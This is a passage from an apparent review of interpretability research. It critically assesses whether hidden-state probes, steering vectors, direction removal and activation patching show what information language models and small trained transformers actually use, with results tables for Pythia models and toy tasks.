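Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct the model's errors by steering. They added a vector to the hidden state, pointing from the model's answer toward either the true answer or the answer their probe had decoded, and ran the remaining layers. The vector was half as long as the hidden state. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length. The table shows how many failures each method repaired.

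| Model and step | Failures | True target | Probe's target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
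| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

Steering toward the true answer shows that a change at this layer can correct the output. In Pythia-1.4B, it could already do so at step 8,000, when the model still failed on three quarters of the trials. This doesn't test whether the network had the true answer, because the researchers supplied it. The probe's target, however, comes from the network's own states, so when steering toward that target repairs the output, it shows that information already in the network is enough to correct some errors once something outside the network has decoded it.

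Poor targets from the probe probably explain most of the early weakness in the smaller model. When the probe's target is the right task, the two interventions are identical, so the difference of 183 repairs at step 8,000 means the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 failures. In separate trials at the same step, it was right on 23% of the model's errors. At that rate, it would have had about 69 right targets here, and 56 repairs would be most of what it could achieve.

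In Pythia-6.9B, steering with the true target repaired only 46% of failures at step 8,000, compared with 87% at the end. Better targets can't explain that increase. Either the network became more responsive to steering, or the choice of layer mattered, since it differed between checkpoints. Data on the target and outcome of each trial would have separated the effect of better targets from that of a more responsive network, but the researchers didn't save it.

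Steering can also make right answers wrong. At step 8,000, steering Pythia-1.4B toward the probe's targets lowered its accuracy over all 400 trials from 25.5% to 23.8%, so it made more right answers wrong than it corrected. At the end of training, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

None of these counts shows that the unmodified network uses the direction. Adding a vector half as long as the state is a large change, and later layers may respond to it in ways that don't occur in a normal run. Researchers can test whether the network normally uses the information by removing it or replacing it with information from another input.

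### Removing what a probe can read

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes read this type perfectly from the last layer's states. They also partly read depth (the number of open brackets) and distance (how far apart two tokens are in the nesting structure), with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 between predicted and true values.

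Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions also had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197 on average. But blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

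These results are good evidence that the network relies on that connection. They are weaker evidence that it never uses depth or distance, because the probes read states from the last layer, where only the readout remains. The attention step might have used the same information earlier. Sharma and colleagues found that removing the probes' directions from the vectors that control attention cut attention to the matching bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. But they report no random control for this test, and removing 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions could disrupt attention whatever those dimensions encode.

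Removing a probe's direction can also have little effect even when the network certainly uses the information. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's direction for the type of the open bracket, accuracy fell much less than when they blocked the connection. They conclude that the network uses this information in its attention pattern rather than in the hidden state. But the readout receives only the final state, so the type of the closing bracket must pass through that state. The removal must therefore have left other traces of the type that the readout could use.

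### Replacing what one position sends to another

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, avoid this problem by replacing everything that one position sends to another. They trained ten-layer networks to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D says which digit, counting from zero at the right, and the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15. The networks were right on 99.83% of new combinations of number and base.

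The formula suggests that a network first computes Bᴰ, then N/Bᴰ, and so on. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the position of the token for D, they explained essentially all of the variation in Bᴰ and 96% of the variation in N/Bᴰ. But they could explain some of this variation even before the network was trained, so part of their success came from the architecture and the inputs.

If the answer positions got N/Bᴰ from the D position, changing what they read there should change the answer. Darade and Thorat replaced the vectors that the answer positions read from the D position with those from another prompt.

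| What differed in the other prompt | Kept the original answer | Switched to the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions therefore used only D from the D position. A probe found N/Bᴰ at the D position, but the network didn't pass it on in any way that affected the answer. A search for the connections the network needs suggested that N, B and D mostly reach the answer positions separately. The network may still compute N/Bᴰ at the answer positions, but the study didn't analyze the computation there.

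A correlation between answers and information couldn't have revealed this. The networks almost always answer correctly, so Karim and colleagues' measure would count nearly all the information about the answer as used, including any at the D position.

### Steering where probes find nothing

A direction can also change the output when the tested probes can't decode the answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples in the prompt. To make one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged a layer's hidden states over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. Nadaf then added the difference to the hidden state during a new run.

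Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, for 72 combinations. Nadaf counted steering as successful if it gave more than 10% accuracy, and decoding as successful if the logit lens put the right token in its top ten for more than 10% of examples at some layer. In 10 combinations, steering succeeded and the logit lens failed. A small neural network trained as a probe could decode the answer in five of those, but every tested decoder failed in the other five. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* takes this to mean that a representation can affect behaviour even if a tested probe can't decode it.

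The result doesn't show that the state already held an answer that the decoders couldn't read. The decoders read states from runs without steering, and the function vector added something new. The vector seems to carry the instruction to perform the task, leaving later layers to work out the answer. When Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the readout, right answers made up only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens on average.

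The five remaining cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. In three of them the task is to name an object's colour, and so few colours are common answers that ten guesses nearly always include the right one. A control probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well as the real probe, so this test could hardly have detected information about the colour even if the states contained it.

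The scoring also differs between steering and decoding. Steering succeeds if the right answer appears anywhere in the first few tokens of the reply, whereas the logit lens is scored only on the answer's first token at the next position. With steering, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital up to 88% of the time, but the logit lens found the right token in the steered states at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's output. If the steered test included that layer, as the unsteered one did, most of the right capitals must have appeared after the first token or as a token the test didn't count. At least part of the gap between steering and decoding would then come from the scoring.
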